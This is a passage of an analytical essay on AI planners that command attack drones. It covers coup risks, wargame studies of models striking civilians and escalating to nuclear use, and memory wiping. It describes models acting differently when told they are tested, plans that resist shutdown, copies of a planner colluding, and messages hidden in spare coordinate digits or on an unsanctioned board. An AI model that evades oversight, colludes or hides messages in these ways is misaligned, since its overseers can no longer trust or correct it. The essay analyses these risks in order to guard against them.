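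The Army tentatively plans to equip 11 divisions and four corps with NGC2 by the end of fiscal year 2032. DefenseScoop's *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years* (2026) reports an October deal to extend the system to more units, starting with I Corps. A flaw that would once have affected one division could then affect a large part of the Army. GAO notes that a second division has been testing a different software prototype. Keeping different software in use would limit how many units a single flaw could affect.

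### Forces that need no soldiers

The memo counted insiders among the threats, and a senior enough insider already has access. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, argues that AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in a country, including an established democracy.

Rulers have always needed other people to use force for them. A president who wants to close the legislature needs officers to pass on the order and soldiers to carry it out, and some of them may refuse. If machines replace those people, the president needs only machines that obey. The machines would not have to replace the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept everyone else from intervening.

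Forethought describes four ways this could happen with military AI. The armed forces might openly build systems that put a leader's orders above the law. A developer or official might secretly train systems to serve them. Someone with far better hacking tools than everyone else might seize many systems at once, especially if they share software. Or a company or official might quietly build a new force, with AI doing the design and manufacturing.

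In a hierarchy of simple weapons, whoever can instruct the planner controls the fleet. They don't need to change the weapons, because an attack drone carries out any properly signed tasking within its limits, regardless of who issued it.

A rough calculation shows why the number of people matters. Suppose each person needed for an unlawful operation has an independent 10% chance of refusing. If the operation needs a hundred people, the chance that nobody refuses is about 1 in 38,000. If it needs three, the chance is 73%. Real refusals, like drone errors, are not independent, because soldiers watch what others do. Forethought points out that coups often succeed by looking inevitable, which deters people who might have resisted.

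Its remedies aim to put several people, or several systems, back in the way:

- No single person should be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Orders should pass through several officials or need approval from several senior ones, possibly with a judge able to veto them.
- Developers should train AI systems to follow the law and to refuse to help with coups, and independent groups should try to break those refusals.
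- Auditors should look for secret loyalties in a model, its training data and the code that produced it.
- Armed forces should use AI from several independent suppliers.

Many safeguards would have to work at the planner or above it, since the attack drones can't judge orders. Requiring several approvals for every strike would be too slow for an officer at a bridge who has two minutes to act. But a limit on how many drones one person may control doesn't slow down individual strikes. One officer could direct forty drones alone, while moving several thousand towards a city would need approval from many people.

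Forethought admits that the rules are hard to write. In a constitutional crisis, officials may disagree about which orders are legal, and a leader could use AI to prepare a convincing justification. A leader could also remove many safeguards while gaining power, though some would be harder to remove than others.

### Human armies also obey unlawful orders

Soldiers are an unreliable check on unlawful orders. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, all of which depended on human forces. Soldiers have a duty to refuse clearly unlawful orders, but many don't, as the massacre at My Lai showed. A planner that reliably refused to attack a parliament would be a stronger safeguard than a conscript who might obey out of fear.

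This weakens the argument less than it seems to, because the count covers the whole world, and mature democracies rarely suffer even attempted military coups. Their soldiers support democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. Many of the armed forces that are furthest ahead with AI planners belong to such countries, which therefore have more of this protection to lose. One change to the model or its instructions can also remove the refusal from every copy of the planner, whereas corrupting a thousand soldiers means persuading many of them.

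Another reply is that the danger is still remote. Forethought wrote in April 2025 that AI would have to become much more capable before these risks arose. Models have improved greatly since then, but attack drones like those in the bridge example still cannot arrest a minister or hold a broadcasting station. They also need people to charge, arm and launch them, any of whom could refuse. The drones could, however, stop loyal units from reaching the capital, which is one part of a coup.

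Some critics of current Pentagon plans have more immediate worries than a coup. *Pete Hegseth's Military of the Future* (Turse, 2026) quotes former officials and spending experts who expect the planned Autonomous Warfare Command to waste money and field untested weapons, partly because it would have its own budget and purchasing powers. Weak oversight of purchasing would also make it harder for outsiders to inspect the systems, and the remedies for a coup depend on such inspection.

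People who want safeguards also disagree about who should own them. Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, treat a supplier's control over its model as the problem, because a company influences what the armed forces can do if it can make the model refuse certain tasks, change it without notice or withdraw it. Wei and Shu want the state to own the refusal rules and to be able to replace any supplier. Forethought sees supplier control partly as a protection, because a government can't rewrite a supplier's terms of service on its own.

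If the state owns every refusal rule, a head of state who controls the relevant ministry can delete the rule against attacking parliament. If the supplier owns them, its chief executive gains a veto over national defence and might insert a secret loyalty. Requiring both the supplier and a separate public body, such as a court or legislature, to approve changes to a few rules would prevent either the ministry or the supplier from changing those rules alone. However, an enemy could benefit from the delay whenever the two approvers disagreed.

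### Does separating planning from execution lower the risk?

Designers can reasonably argue that a hierarchy is safer than its alternatives, because they can test and limit each part separately. Scharre allows that the risks of extremely simple autonomous weapons may be manageable if people use the weapons only in limited, controlled settings. It's much harder to predict when a complex weapon will fail. An attack drone that only recognises vehicles can go through thousands of trials, and its onboard limits hold no matter what the planner sends.

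Separating the planner from the weapons also creates a point where someone can inspect the plan. In Wei and Shu's layered design, the AI model produces recommendations that no weapon can execute. Separate, state-owned software checks them against its rules, and an authorised person must approve anything consequential. The system records the model's version, its inputs and every human intervention. The design is conceptual, so no results show how well it works or how much time it adds.

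A check that catches nine out of ten of the planner's errors would cut the chance of misdirecting all forty drones from 2% to 0.2%, and the expected number of wrong strikes from 0.8 to 0.08. But the check has to fail for different reasons from the planner. Software that compares the tasking with the map that misled the planner will find no mismatch, and an officer who looks at the same map may also miss the error.

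The F-18 shootdown is the best evidence against relying on tests of each part separately. A test of the launcher would have shown that it fired when ready, as designed, and a test of the battalion's procedures could have shown that the order was sensible. Only a trial that combined automatic mode, launchers on standby and an order to make them ready would have exposed the danger. A hierarchy needs such trials for every type of message that passes between its levels, including those sent after a last-minute change to the rules.

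How much separation helps depends on what it replaces. Forty drones that each carried a capable model and planned their own attacks would be worse in most respects, because they could still share a fault and an officer would have to inspect forty changing plans instead of one. Forty human crews make plenty of mistakes, but they seldom make the same one at the same time unless somebody briefed them all wrongly. The Defense Science Board records a third friendly-fire incident from 2003, in which an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery that looked like an enemy missile site. The error was serious, but the attack involved only one battery.

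An armed force could recover some of this independence by dividing the fleet between two planners with twenty drones each. If each planner has a 2% chance of error, the expected number of wrong strikes stays at 0.8. The chance of forty wrong strikes falls from 2% to 0.04%, while the chance of exactly twenty rises from zero to 3.9%, so the commander would face smaller disasters about twice as often.

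This works only if the planners are different. Two copies of the same model using the same map could fail together, and the chance of forty wrong strikes might be close to 2% again. Using separate suppliers, as Forethought recommends for other reasons, would reduce the risk of shared model faults but not of shared map errors. The two planners would also need a network to agree on which vehicles each attacks, and a fault or an intruder could reach both through that network.

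## How do language models behave when they plan the use of force?

The 2% error rate in the earlier calculations represented a planner that misreads a map. A planner can also read the map correctly and order an attack it shouldn't, such as a strike on the eastern road while refugees are walking along it. Judging whether to attack is a different skill from getting ten drones to the right place. Researchers have tested this judgment by having language models choose targets, advise leaders and run countries in simulated wars.

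### Choosing targets

In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) put GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 in charge of fictional countries during an air war. In each run, one model played all six countries for 14 turns. Every turn, the model picked three actions for each country from a list of 30, and the software summarised all the moves before the next turn.

Half the menu consisted of strikes. Five were on military targets, five on "dual-use" targets that serve both civilians and armed forces, such as ports and power stations, and five on civilian targets, including a hospital, a refugee camp and a residential city. The menu named each target, so civilian strikes did not result from misidentified targets. Drinkall counted every civilian strike as a violation of the law of war, and counted dual-use strikes separately because they can be lawful.

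To compare the harm, Drinkall gave each dual-use and civilian target a notional death toll, averaged from three real attacks. The toll was 5 for a bridge on a supply route, for example, and 210 for a hospital. Each model completed 30 runs:

| | Llama 3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with at least one civilian strike | About two-thirds | About one-third | About one-sixth |
| Civilian strikes per run | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
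| Dual-use strikes per run | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |
| Notional deaths per dual-use or civilian strike, last five turns | 37.4 | 22.0 | 23.3 |

In civilian strikes per run, only the gap between Llama and Gemini was statistically reliable. The models hardly differed on dual-use targets.

Even Llama chose a civilian target only about 1.4% of the time, but a run contained up to 252 actions, so most of its runs still included a violation. The violations came in clusters, with Gemini's 27 civilian strikes all falling in five runs and Llama's 104 in twenty, a little over five per affected run for both. The two models therefore seem to have differed mainly in how often they began attacking civilians, and much less in how many strikes they made once they had begun, although five runs is a small sample.

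The average toll per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. A short test could miss this increase, but a planner that runs a battle all night would spend most of its time in the later stages.

Drinkall tested for regional bias by setting the same crisis in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East. The region made no clear difference to strikes on civilian targets, but Gemini chose 82% more strikes on dual-use targets in the Middle East than in the South China Sea. Each model had only ten runs per region, so the test could have missed smaller biases.

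Drinkall acknowledges that a list of options in which half are strikes may encourage aggression. A better list would probably have led to fewer strikes on civilian targets, but bombing a refugee camp is unlawful whatever options the model is given.

Newer models do better on a test that resembles staff work more closely. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models 136 scenarios drawn from real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed, and asked them what to do. Military lawyers prepared checklists for grading the answers. Claude Opus 4.6 complied with applicable legal constraints 92% of the time, GPT-5.4 Pro 88.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 85%. Three small models that can run on a laptop complied 31% to 39% of the time. Their low scores would matter if jamming cut the planner off from its data centre and a small model on a truck took over.

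Disproportionate force made up 38% of the violations and attacks on protected sites another 27%. Models that noticed more of the legal constraints also broke fewer, which suggests that models broke rules mainly because they overlooked them. When Li and colleagues had models reason explicitly before answering, compliance rose by 2.5 to 5.5 percentage points.

Conflicting reports reduced decision quality much more than missing ones. Claude's score for decision quality fell from 0.84 to 0.74 when 40% of the tactical information was removed, and to 0.48 when 40% was replaced by contradictory reports from apparently credible sources. Models tended to pick one report and ignore the other. An enemy who plants decoys at the bridge would be trying to make the scouts' reports conflict in this way.

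The compliance scores are less precise than they look. The three language models that judged compliance using the lawyers' checklists were also among the models being tested. In a check on 27 scenarios, the three judges disagreed with human experts in 7% to 15% of cases, about the same as the best model's violation rate.

### Escalation in simulated crises

Drinkall adapted the method from wargames that Rivera and colleagues ran in 2024 with five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five escalated at first. They chose peaceful actions more often than violent ones, but most of them occasionally made a sudden violent or nuclear move. Xu and colleagues found similar behavior in 12 newer models in 2025.

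In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 longer games with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played itself once. In each game, two models led rival nuclear powers. Each turn, they assessed the situation, predicted the other side's move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at once, and the software occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one to simulate an accident.

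| Share of its games in which the model | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threatened a strategic nuclear strike, or went further | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Gemini's 7% comes from one game, in which it deliberately chose all-out war. GPT-5.2's 14% comes from two games, and in both the accident rule turned a lesser nuclear move into all-out war.

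The study became known for the figure of 95%, but sources use it for two different results. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) gives it as the share of games with nuclear threats, while *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) gives it as the share with tactical nuclear use. These can both be correct, because a game counts towards the second figure if either side used tactical nuclear weapons, whereas the table counts each model separately.

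GPT-5.2's behaviour depended heavily on whether a game had a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Against other models, it won none of its four games without a deadline and six of its eight with one. A tester who had seen only the open-ended games would have called it the most restrained of the three models. Payne notes that only particular scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed.

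In 21 games, no model chose any of the eight options that gave something up, which ranged from a minimal concession to complete surrender. The mildest option any model chose was a return to the starting position, which accounted for 6.9% of choices. Models that were losing at most reduced their level of violence.

There are at least two explanations for the escalation. Panda and Reddie point to the training text, because strategists have written far more about threats and resolve than about how to back down. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect the design of the war games. At Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, they had models play two nuclear powers in a border dispute. In the first two versions, the models set their own aims and found ways out of the crisis, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. In the third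 version, that side was given the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms, and nuclear weapons were used. This second explanation is still a hypothesis, because it rests on three versions of one game and only a few runs of each.

Both explanations suggest that the planner in the bridge example could behave the same way. If the cause is the training text, the planner has probably learned from it too. If the cause is an explicit objective, the planner always has an explicit objective. It also has a deadline, because the two surviving vehicles will reach the bridge at 03:10. An armed force could easily test the deadline's effect by giving a planner the same column with and without the deadline and counting how often it drops the rule about civilians within 40 metres. None of these studies ran such a test.

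Panda and Reddie also object that games between models provide no evidence of how human leaders would behave in a nuclear crisis. That is a good reason not to use the games to predict what presidents would do, but it doesn't apply when the model is the planner, because a commander needs to know how the model itself behaves.

### Asking the same question twice

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026) measured how consistent such judgments are. The researchers gave eight models 151 scenarios, varied the country and the wording, and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. They are from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and Scale AI, which also builds planning software for the Pentagon.

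In the crisis scenarios, the share of answers that threatened or used nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for GLM, another Chinese model. Nearly all of these were threats, and no model chose to use nuclear weapons in 2% or more of its answers. The five answers a model gave to the same crisis question all agreed in only 43% of cases, and in 24% they included both nuclear and non-nuclear answers.

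The models ran at a setting that allows a fair amount of randomness. An armed force could reduce the randomness, which would make the answers more repeatable but not better. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model in a crisis and also chose nuclear use most often.

The models' answers also depended on which country was deciding. Averaged across the models, 31% of answers were nuclear when it was North Korea and 10% when it was the United States. Jensen and colleagues decline to call this bias, since countries have different nuclear doctrines. But a test that names only one country is weak evidence of how the same model would advise another.

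### Exercises and war

A commander would want to use the same planner in training and in combat, so that staff learn how it behaves. This works only if the planner behaves the same way in both.

In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, how willing they would be to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. The scenarios varied the chance of success, public support, civilian and military deaths, and cost. Half the prompts began with the extra sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values". With that sentence, the average score fell from 20.7 to 7.3, and every model's score went down. Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 26.8 to almost zero.

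The sentence also changed what the answers depended on. The chance of success had the largest effect for 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, but civilian deaths had the largest effect for 12 when it was included. This was mostly because success and public support had less effect. Chupilkin found no clear overall increase in the relative weight of civilian deaths.

A model can mistake a real attack for a simulated one. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude models told they were in a simulation discounted evidence that they were attacking real computer systems.

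A planner that treats an exercise as a test of its values may be more careful there than in war, and officers who approve it based on the exercise would then expect too much restraint. A planner that mistakes a real battle for an exercise may be reckless because it treats the people in it as fictional. The two are easy to confuse because a good exercise uses the same maps, message formats and kinds of orders as a war.

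An armed force can partly protect itself by not relying on the planner to tell exercises from real operations. The attack drones already check a digital signature on each tasking. If exercises used a separate signature that armed drones reject, a training order could not cause a real strike, whether the planner believed it was in an exercise or a war. This would not make the planner's behavior in exercises a better guide to its behavior in war.

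Refusals depend on presentation too. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine models tested answered when the same decision was a move in an academic game. Li and colleagues found that the leading commercial models refused scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused equally violent scenarios from the former Soviet Union. Refusals like these are a poor safeguard because they depend more on the topic or wording than on whether the attack is lawful.

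### From test prompts to a military staff

Most of these experiments test choices such as whether to start a war or threaten a nuclear strike. The planner at the bridge doesn't face those choices, because the commander has already decided to use force. Red Lines and WARBENCH are closer to the planner's task because they concern targets, but none of the studies had a model write taskings for drones.

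The models were also tested without many of the safeguards they would have in service, such as rules of engagement, lists of protected sites, software that blocks certain orders, and lawyers. These could prevent many of the violations. A database of hospitals would stop most strikes on hospitals, however poor the model's judgment. But an armed force could also train a model to favour speed. *Testing the Limits* (2026), by Shoker, a former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, and Dorsey, argues for testing the model together with its data, screens, operators, chain of command and pace of work. It adds that AI companies' tests of whether a model is safe to release leave out the law of war and military decision support.

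Another weakness is that the models tested in Red Lines and by Payne are old, with several successors by the end of 2026. Newer models score well enough on WARBENCH to suggest that judgment about targets improves with capability, but WARBENCH and Red Lines are too different to establish a trend. Chupilkin found that models from the summer of 2026 were still sensitive to being tested.

### Would a tired officer do worse?

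At 03:00 on the third night of a battle, an officer is tired and frightened and may have lost friends, whereas a planner would apply the same checklist as at noon. *Warfare* (2026) makes this case for autonomous weapons, which feel no fear and don't forget their orders. It adds that machines might report their actions more openly than soldiers do, citing research in which up to 45% of soldiers and 60% of Marines would not report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person. *Designing Lawful Military AI* (Assaad and Dorsey, 2025) describes the wider hope that AI will reduce human error and limit harm to civilians.

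The argument is plausible, and the WARBENCH results give it some support. A model that complies with the law 92% of the time may well do better than an exhausted lieutenant. But WARBENCH, Red Lines and the Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark include no human results for comparison.

*Human vs. Machine* (2024) is the closest study to a direct comparison of language models with human commanders. It gave models and human experts the same wargame about a crisis between the United States and China. The two groups agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions and differed systematically on the rest, in ways that depended on the model. Jensen and colleagues cite the study as evidence that models can be more aggressive than experts. However, it used models that are now old and did not assess whether the choices were lawful, and its experts did not face the sleep loss of commanding a real battle.

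In an experiment that the Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes, people approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from a decision-support system. This shows whom people trust, but not whose advice is more lawful.

A direct comparison would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could give the same scenarios to models, to rested officers and to officers who had been awake for 30 hours, and have military lawyers grade the answers without knowing who wrote them. Until somebody does this, whether planners would be more or less lawful than people is untested.

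### When a weapon carries out the answer

In all these experiments, a model's bad answer was only recorded as data. When a model advises a staff, an officer can reject a bad answer. A planner that controls weapons turns its answers into taskings, and if nobody has to approve each tasking, a bad one may reach a drone before any person sees it.

Reducing a model's answer to the fields of a drone's tasking removes much of what makes the answer cautious. Jensen and colleagues let the models reject the listed options on a sample of questions and write their own. The models mostly combined options or attached conditions, and all 14 answers that rejected the list on arms control proposed conditional cooperation. If a model advises an officer to strike only after someone has checked for people on foot, the officer can follow that condition. An attack drone reads only the fields of its tasking, so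 if the planner leaves its doubt out of them, the drone attacks regardless.

A staff that receives advice can ask again and would notice if the second answer contradicted the first, but a planner normally acts on its first answer. It could draft every plan five times and alert an officer whenever the drafts disagree. At the rate of disagreement in the nuclear benchmark, though, it would alert the officer about 57% of the time. Nobody has measured the rate for decisions like those at the bridge.

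Small violation rates add up over many decisions. Suppose a planner faces ten decisions a night that are as hard as the WARBENCH scenarios, complies with the law in 92% of them, and makes its errors independently. The chance of a night without a violation is $0.92^{10}$, or about 43%. With explicit reasoning, Claude's compliance rose to 94.5%, which would raise the chance to 57%. Most decisions on an ordinary night would be easier than these, which should raise the chance further, but the planner would also make many more than ten, which would lower it.

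A refusal during an operation can have consequences that a refusal in a benchmark does not. GPT-5.4 Pro refused 18% of the WARBENCH scenarios, and the only effect was missing results. Suppose instead that a planner has sent twelve drones to strike at 03:00 and refuses to continue at 02:58. The drones still have valid taskings and will strike unless someone recalls them. A planner that may refuse therefore needs a way to recall weapons it has already sent, or a person ready to take over at once.

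An armed force could instruct the planner to consult an officer about anything doubtful, but as *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) points out, the model would still have to interpret that instruction. At the bridge, it could classify 200 people on foot as a routine change in traffic and send the next four drones without consulting an officer.

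## Does wiping memory make the weapons or the whole system safer?

Wiping a drone's memory protects military secrets and makes the drone easier to test. It does much less to control what the drone does on its next mission, because the planner assigns that mission and may still have a lot of information about the last one. Wiping the planner's memory too partly solves this problem, but it also deletes information that protects people, such as the location of a clinic.

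### Four kinds of memory

A hierarchy has several kinds of memory, and wiping one can leave the others intact. Learned weights are the numbers that training sets inside a model, such as the model an attack drone uses to recognise a tracked vehicle. Working context is what a machine keeps track of during a mission. Stored data, such as maps and camera footage, stays on the device when the power is off. Logs are records kept elsewhere, usually at headquarters.

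| Memory | Example at the bridge | What a wipe removes | Main reason to wipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned weights | The drone's ability to recognise armoured vehicles | The ability itself or, if technicians reload the approved version, only the changes made in the field | Secrecy on capture; no drift between missions |
| Working context | Which vehicles the other drones have already hit | The drone's knowledge of the mission so far | Repeatable behaviour; no aims that outlast the mission |
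| Stored data on the device | Encryption keys, maps, camera footage | Whatever an enemy could read from a captured drone | Secrecy on capture |
| Logs kept elsewhere | Headquarters' copies of taskings and approvals | The evidence of what happened | Secrecy, or hiding a mistake |

A one-way drone that hits its target destroys its own memory, so wiping matters mainly for drones that turn back or crash without exploding, and for the scouts, which may fly every night. If a drone briefly loses power in flight and restarts with an empty working context, it may no longer have the planner's recall order. A routine wipe is therefore safest between missions.

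Deleting data doesn't always undo its effects. If a company trains new weights on footage from the bridge, deleting the footage afterward doesn't change the weights.

### Secrecy, testing and drift

Zeroisation means erasing a device's keys and other secrets so that nobody who captures it can read them. In 2001 an American EP-3E surveillance aircraft collided with a Chinese fighter and had to land on the island of Hainan. Its crew smashed equipment by hand but did not destroy everything. A small drone has no crew, so its software has to erase its secrets. This can be very quick if the drone encrypts everything it stores, because deleting one short key then makes the rest unreadable. FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for encryption hardware, requires a way to zeroise keys. At the higher security levels, the hardware must erase them automatically when someone opens the case.

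Capture is hard to detect. An opened case is a clear sign, but a long loss of radio contact is not, because jamming also causes it. If drones erased their keys after ten minutes without contact, they would lose their maps and target descriptions too, and an enemy could disable them with a jammer.

Zeroisation mostly protects the rest of the fleet, since it stops an enemy from studying the software that every other drone carries. It has little effect on whom the drones attack.

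The best safety reason for wiping memory is that it makes tests more informative. A stateless drone keeps nothing from one task to the next, so the same camera images and the same tasking should produce the same behaviour on its first mission and its fiftieth. If a drone instead remembered its last ten missions, and each could have gone in five ways that matter, it could begin its next mission in any of $5^{10}$, or about 9.8 million, states, and testers could try only a few of them. After an accident, engineers can also reproduce a stateless drone's error by giving it the same images and tasking.

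Wiping also stops small changes from building up from one flight to the next. If drones adjusted their own recognition thresholds, a goal of the Swarm Forge project, reloading the approved software before each flight would restore the tested value. The threshold could still drift during a flight.

The remaining reason to wipe memory is that a machine that remembers nothing can't pursue a goal of its own from one mission to the next. The attack drones couldn't do that even with memory, so this argument matters much more for the planner. The best-known version of the argument comes from a report that was not about weapons.

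### Drexler's case for bounded services

Much early work on the dangers of advanced AI assumed a single agent that learns, remembers and pursues its goals for years. Such an agent would have reason to gather resources and to stop anyone from switching it off, because both would help with almost any long-term goal. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed getting the same abilities from many separate services, each of which does a limited job. The safety case rests on several claims:

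- Engineers can separate learning from acting. A system can work with fixed weights while its makers train and test the next version elsewhere.
- A bounded task gives a system no reason to make long-term plans. Translation software may draw on a great deal of history and chemistry, but its job ends with the translated text, and any effort it spends on other things makes it less efficient.
- A component can't pass on information that it doesn't have. Engineers can therefore limit a whole system by limiting what goes into each part.
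- Fresh copies of a model, with no memory of earlier problems, have little opportunity to work together against their users.

Drexler's later essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World* adds a division of roles modelled on human institutions. Competing models propose plans, and people choose among them with the help of AI critics that point out problems. Specialised systems then carry out tasks within fixed limits and budgets, while others monitor the results. Drexler argues that this structure can produce trustworthy results even when no single component is reliable. He also lists remaining risks, including human misuse, models that behave well only during testing, and situations unlike those in training.

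The attack drones at the bridge fit this design well because each is limited to one type of target, 800 metres of road and less than half an hour. The planner fits it badly, since it proposes the plan, assigns the drones and judges the results, jobs that Drexler would divide. The duty officer may approve the plan but has no competing plan to compare it with. If an armed force wipes its drones' memory and changes nothing else, it applies Drexler's idea only to the machines least likely to develop long-term goals.

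### Bounded parts and unbounded plans

Critics of the report replied that a system can be unbounded even if each of its parts is bounded. For example, a plan maker might work for an hour, write a plan and shut down. A plan executor then reads the plan, carries out the next step, records the result and shuts down too. Neither program runs for long or keeps any memory between runs. But if other software keeps restarting them, together they can pursue a goal for a year, because the plan serves as their memory.

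Suppose a commander orders a planner to keep the enemy from crossing the river all summer. A sensible plan would protect the radio relays and hold drones in reserve, and it might have the system resist being taken offline during an attack. These same intermediate goals make a long-lived agent dangerous, and the plan would contain them even though no single program had kept them in memory.

Drexler concedes much of this. He accepts that services can in principle be fully general, so a combination of them could behave like any agent, including a dangerous one. He calls the unintended emergence of such behaviour "a real concern" and leaves how to avoid it to further study. But he expects harmful interactions among services to be common, so researchers would be familiar with them long before anyone faced a single all-powerful agent. He also expects senior people to keep strategic decisions for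 themselves, because an AI system that can make excellent decisions can offer excellent options instead, and strategy usually leaves people time to choose.

Defenders of the approach add that a written plan is easier to correct than a goal hidden inside a model, because an officer can read the plan and delete, for example, a line about staying online.

These answers are weakest for a planner in combat. Drexler himself expects the need for speed to favour direct AI control of tactical decisions, such as those in missile guidance. The planner at the bridge has tactical deadlines, but over a summer its nightly choices could add up to a strategy that no senior officer chose. Writing a plan that people can understand also takes effort, so an armed force in a hurry could have the plan maker write only for the executor, in a form that no officer can read.

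### How history returns through the tasking

The limits of wiping are easier to see with symbols. Let $a$ be the drone's action, $o$ what its sensors observe, $m$ its tasking and $s$ whatever it has kept from earlier missions. Then

$$a=f(o,m,s)$$

Wiping the drone before every flight gives $s$ the same blank value each time, so it no longer makes any difference and the equation becomes $a=f(o,m)$. But the planner writes the tasking, and it draws on the history of earlier missions, $h$. So $m=g(h)$, and

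$$a=f(o,\,g(h))$$

The wipe removes history from $f$ but not from $g$, so the past still affects what the drone does even though the drone stores no record of it.

If the armed force wipes the planner's memory too, the planner must learn about the situation from another source. In most command systems that would be the shared battlefield picture $p$, a common map of units, targets and recent events. The picture depends on the history $h$, so $p=k(h)$, and the tasking becomes $m=g(k(h))$. The planner then knows only the parts of the past that the picture contains, though these may include most of what it needs.

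A planner built on a language model may have no memory of its own to wipe. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes a common design in which ordinary software outside the model stores its notes, permissions and rules for when to stop. The model can use this information only when the software includes it in the prompt. Deleting the notes would have some effect, but the software could write similar ones from the battlefield picture the next evening. The paper also reports that small changes in how the software presents stored information can change the model's behaviour. Two accurate summaries of the same night might therefore lead to different plans.

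History can also affect the drone in other ways. If its makers retrain the recognition model on past footage, they change $f$, though they can test the new version before releasing it. The drone's camera also captures the results of earlier attacks, such as wrecks on the road, so $o$ depends on history.

### The bridge on two nights

Suppose a civilian car was driving between the two armoured vehicles that survived the first strike on the first night. The four drones assigned to those vehicles turned away because of the rule against striking within 40 metres of a car. The planner sent four more, which also turned away. Both armoured vehicles crossed the bridge. Of the sixteen drones launched, eight struck and eight landed safely.

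The commander gives the same order the next evening. The order doesn't include the 40-metre figure, which was the planner's own interpretation of "spare civilian traffic". A planner that has a record of half its drones turning away might treat 40 metres as too cautious and write 15 metres into the new taskings.

At 03:00 on the second night, a drone approaches an armoured vehicle with a car 25 metres behind it. It dives under the new tasking, but would have turned away under the first night's. The drone and its observation $o$ are the same in both cases, and the drone has no memory of the first night. In symbols, $f(o,40)$ is "turn away" and $f(o,15)$ is "strike".

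| What the armed force wipes after the first night | Where the planner can still learn about that night | Distance it sets | What the drone does |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drones | Its own notes | 15 metres | Strikes |
| The drones and the planner | The shared picture, which lists eight aborted attacks and the car | 15 metres | Strikes |
| The drones, the planner and the picture | Nowhere | 40 metres, if it interprets the order as it did before | Turns away |

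Even the last row depends on what the commander says. If the commander adds that two vehicles got across last night and it must not happen again, the planner learns the history again from the order and might choose 15 metres after all.

Wiping everything can also delete information that protects people. Suppose that on the first night a scout also saw villagers carrying wounded people into a farmhouse beside the eastern road, and an officer marked the building as an aid post on the shared picture. The wipe that restores the 40-metre rule also deletes that marking, so the planner could then choose a stretch of road right beside the farmhouse.

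The officer who approves the plan also needs the record, because a distance of 15 metres doesn't look wrong unless the officer knows it was 40 the night before. If the screen shows only the new plan, the officer has to remember the old figure.

A better policy would be for the armed force to reset every limit in the taskings to the last figure an officer approved, but keep the list of aid posts and other protected places. The planner could still propose 15 metres, but an officer would have to accept the change. This would work because it controls what information passes from one night to the next, whichever machine stores it.

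### Planners that can leave one another messages

So far the example has had only one planner. A larger force might run many copies, one for each stretch of front, and start each copy fresh every night. Drexler considers when AI systems could deceive their users together, and lists the conditions that make this easier or harder:

| Easier | Harder |
|---|---|
| A few systems | Many systems |
| Partial cooperation is enough | One system that refuses spoils the plan |
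| Similar systems with shared histories and goals | Different systems, some with opposed goals |
| Repeated decisions, with actions that all can see | Single decisions, with actions that are mostly hidden |
| Each system knows how the others are placed | The systems know little about one another |

Copies of one planner that share a battlefield picture nearly match the left-hand column. They are alike, they make similar decisions every night, and each can see from the picture what the others have done. Nightly wipes erase the copies' own memories but leave most of these conditions in place.

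A tasking can also carry more information than a drone needs. Drone 23's area consists of four map coordinates, or eight numbers. If each number has two more decimal digits than the drone can use, one tasking has 16 spare digits, which can hold about 53 bits. Twelve taskings can hold about 80 characters of text. The drones would ignore the spare digits, but a later planner that reads old taskings could read a message in them. This calculation shows only that a message would fit, not that any planner has sent one. Rounding the coordinates before storing them would remove the spare digits.

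In August 2026 METR, which independently evaluates AI systems, found that supposedly isolated AI agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board. An armed force that relies on wiping memory therefore has to look for places where one copy of a planner could leave information for another, including free-text notes on the shared map.

Testers could check a planner's notes by having a different model continue the work from them. If the second model does much worse than the planner, the notes may contain information that only the planner can use. The second model might also be less capable, so testers would need to compare the two on notes written by people.

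### What investigators and planners lose

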